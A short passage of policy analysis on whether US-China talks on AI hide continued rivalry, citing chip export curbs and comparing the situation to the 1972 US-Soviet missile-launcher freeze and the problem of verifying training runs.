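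The least hopeful view is that the talk hides continued competition. This view best fits the evidence on the American side, where Trump's government restricted chips in the same week that it promised guardrails. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs to test the détente. Chinese ministries threatened countermeasures while Chinese companies raised money for self-improving AI.

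But rivals can compete and still agree on real limits. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, though they kept adding warheads to each missile. The deal was possible partly because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Washington and Beijing can't yet count each other's training runs, so even if both leaders wanted a slowdown, each would have trouble trusting the other to keep to it.
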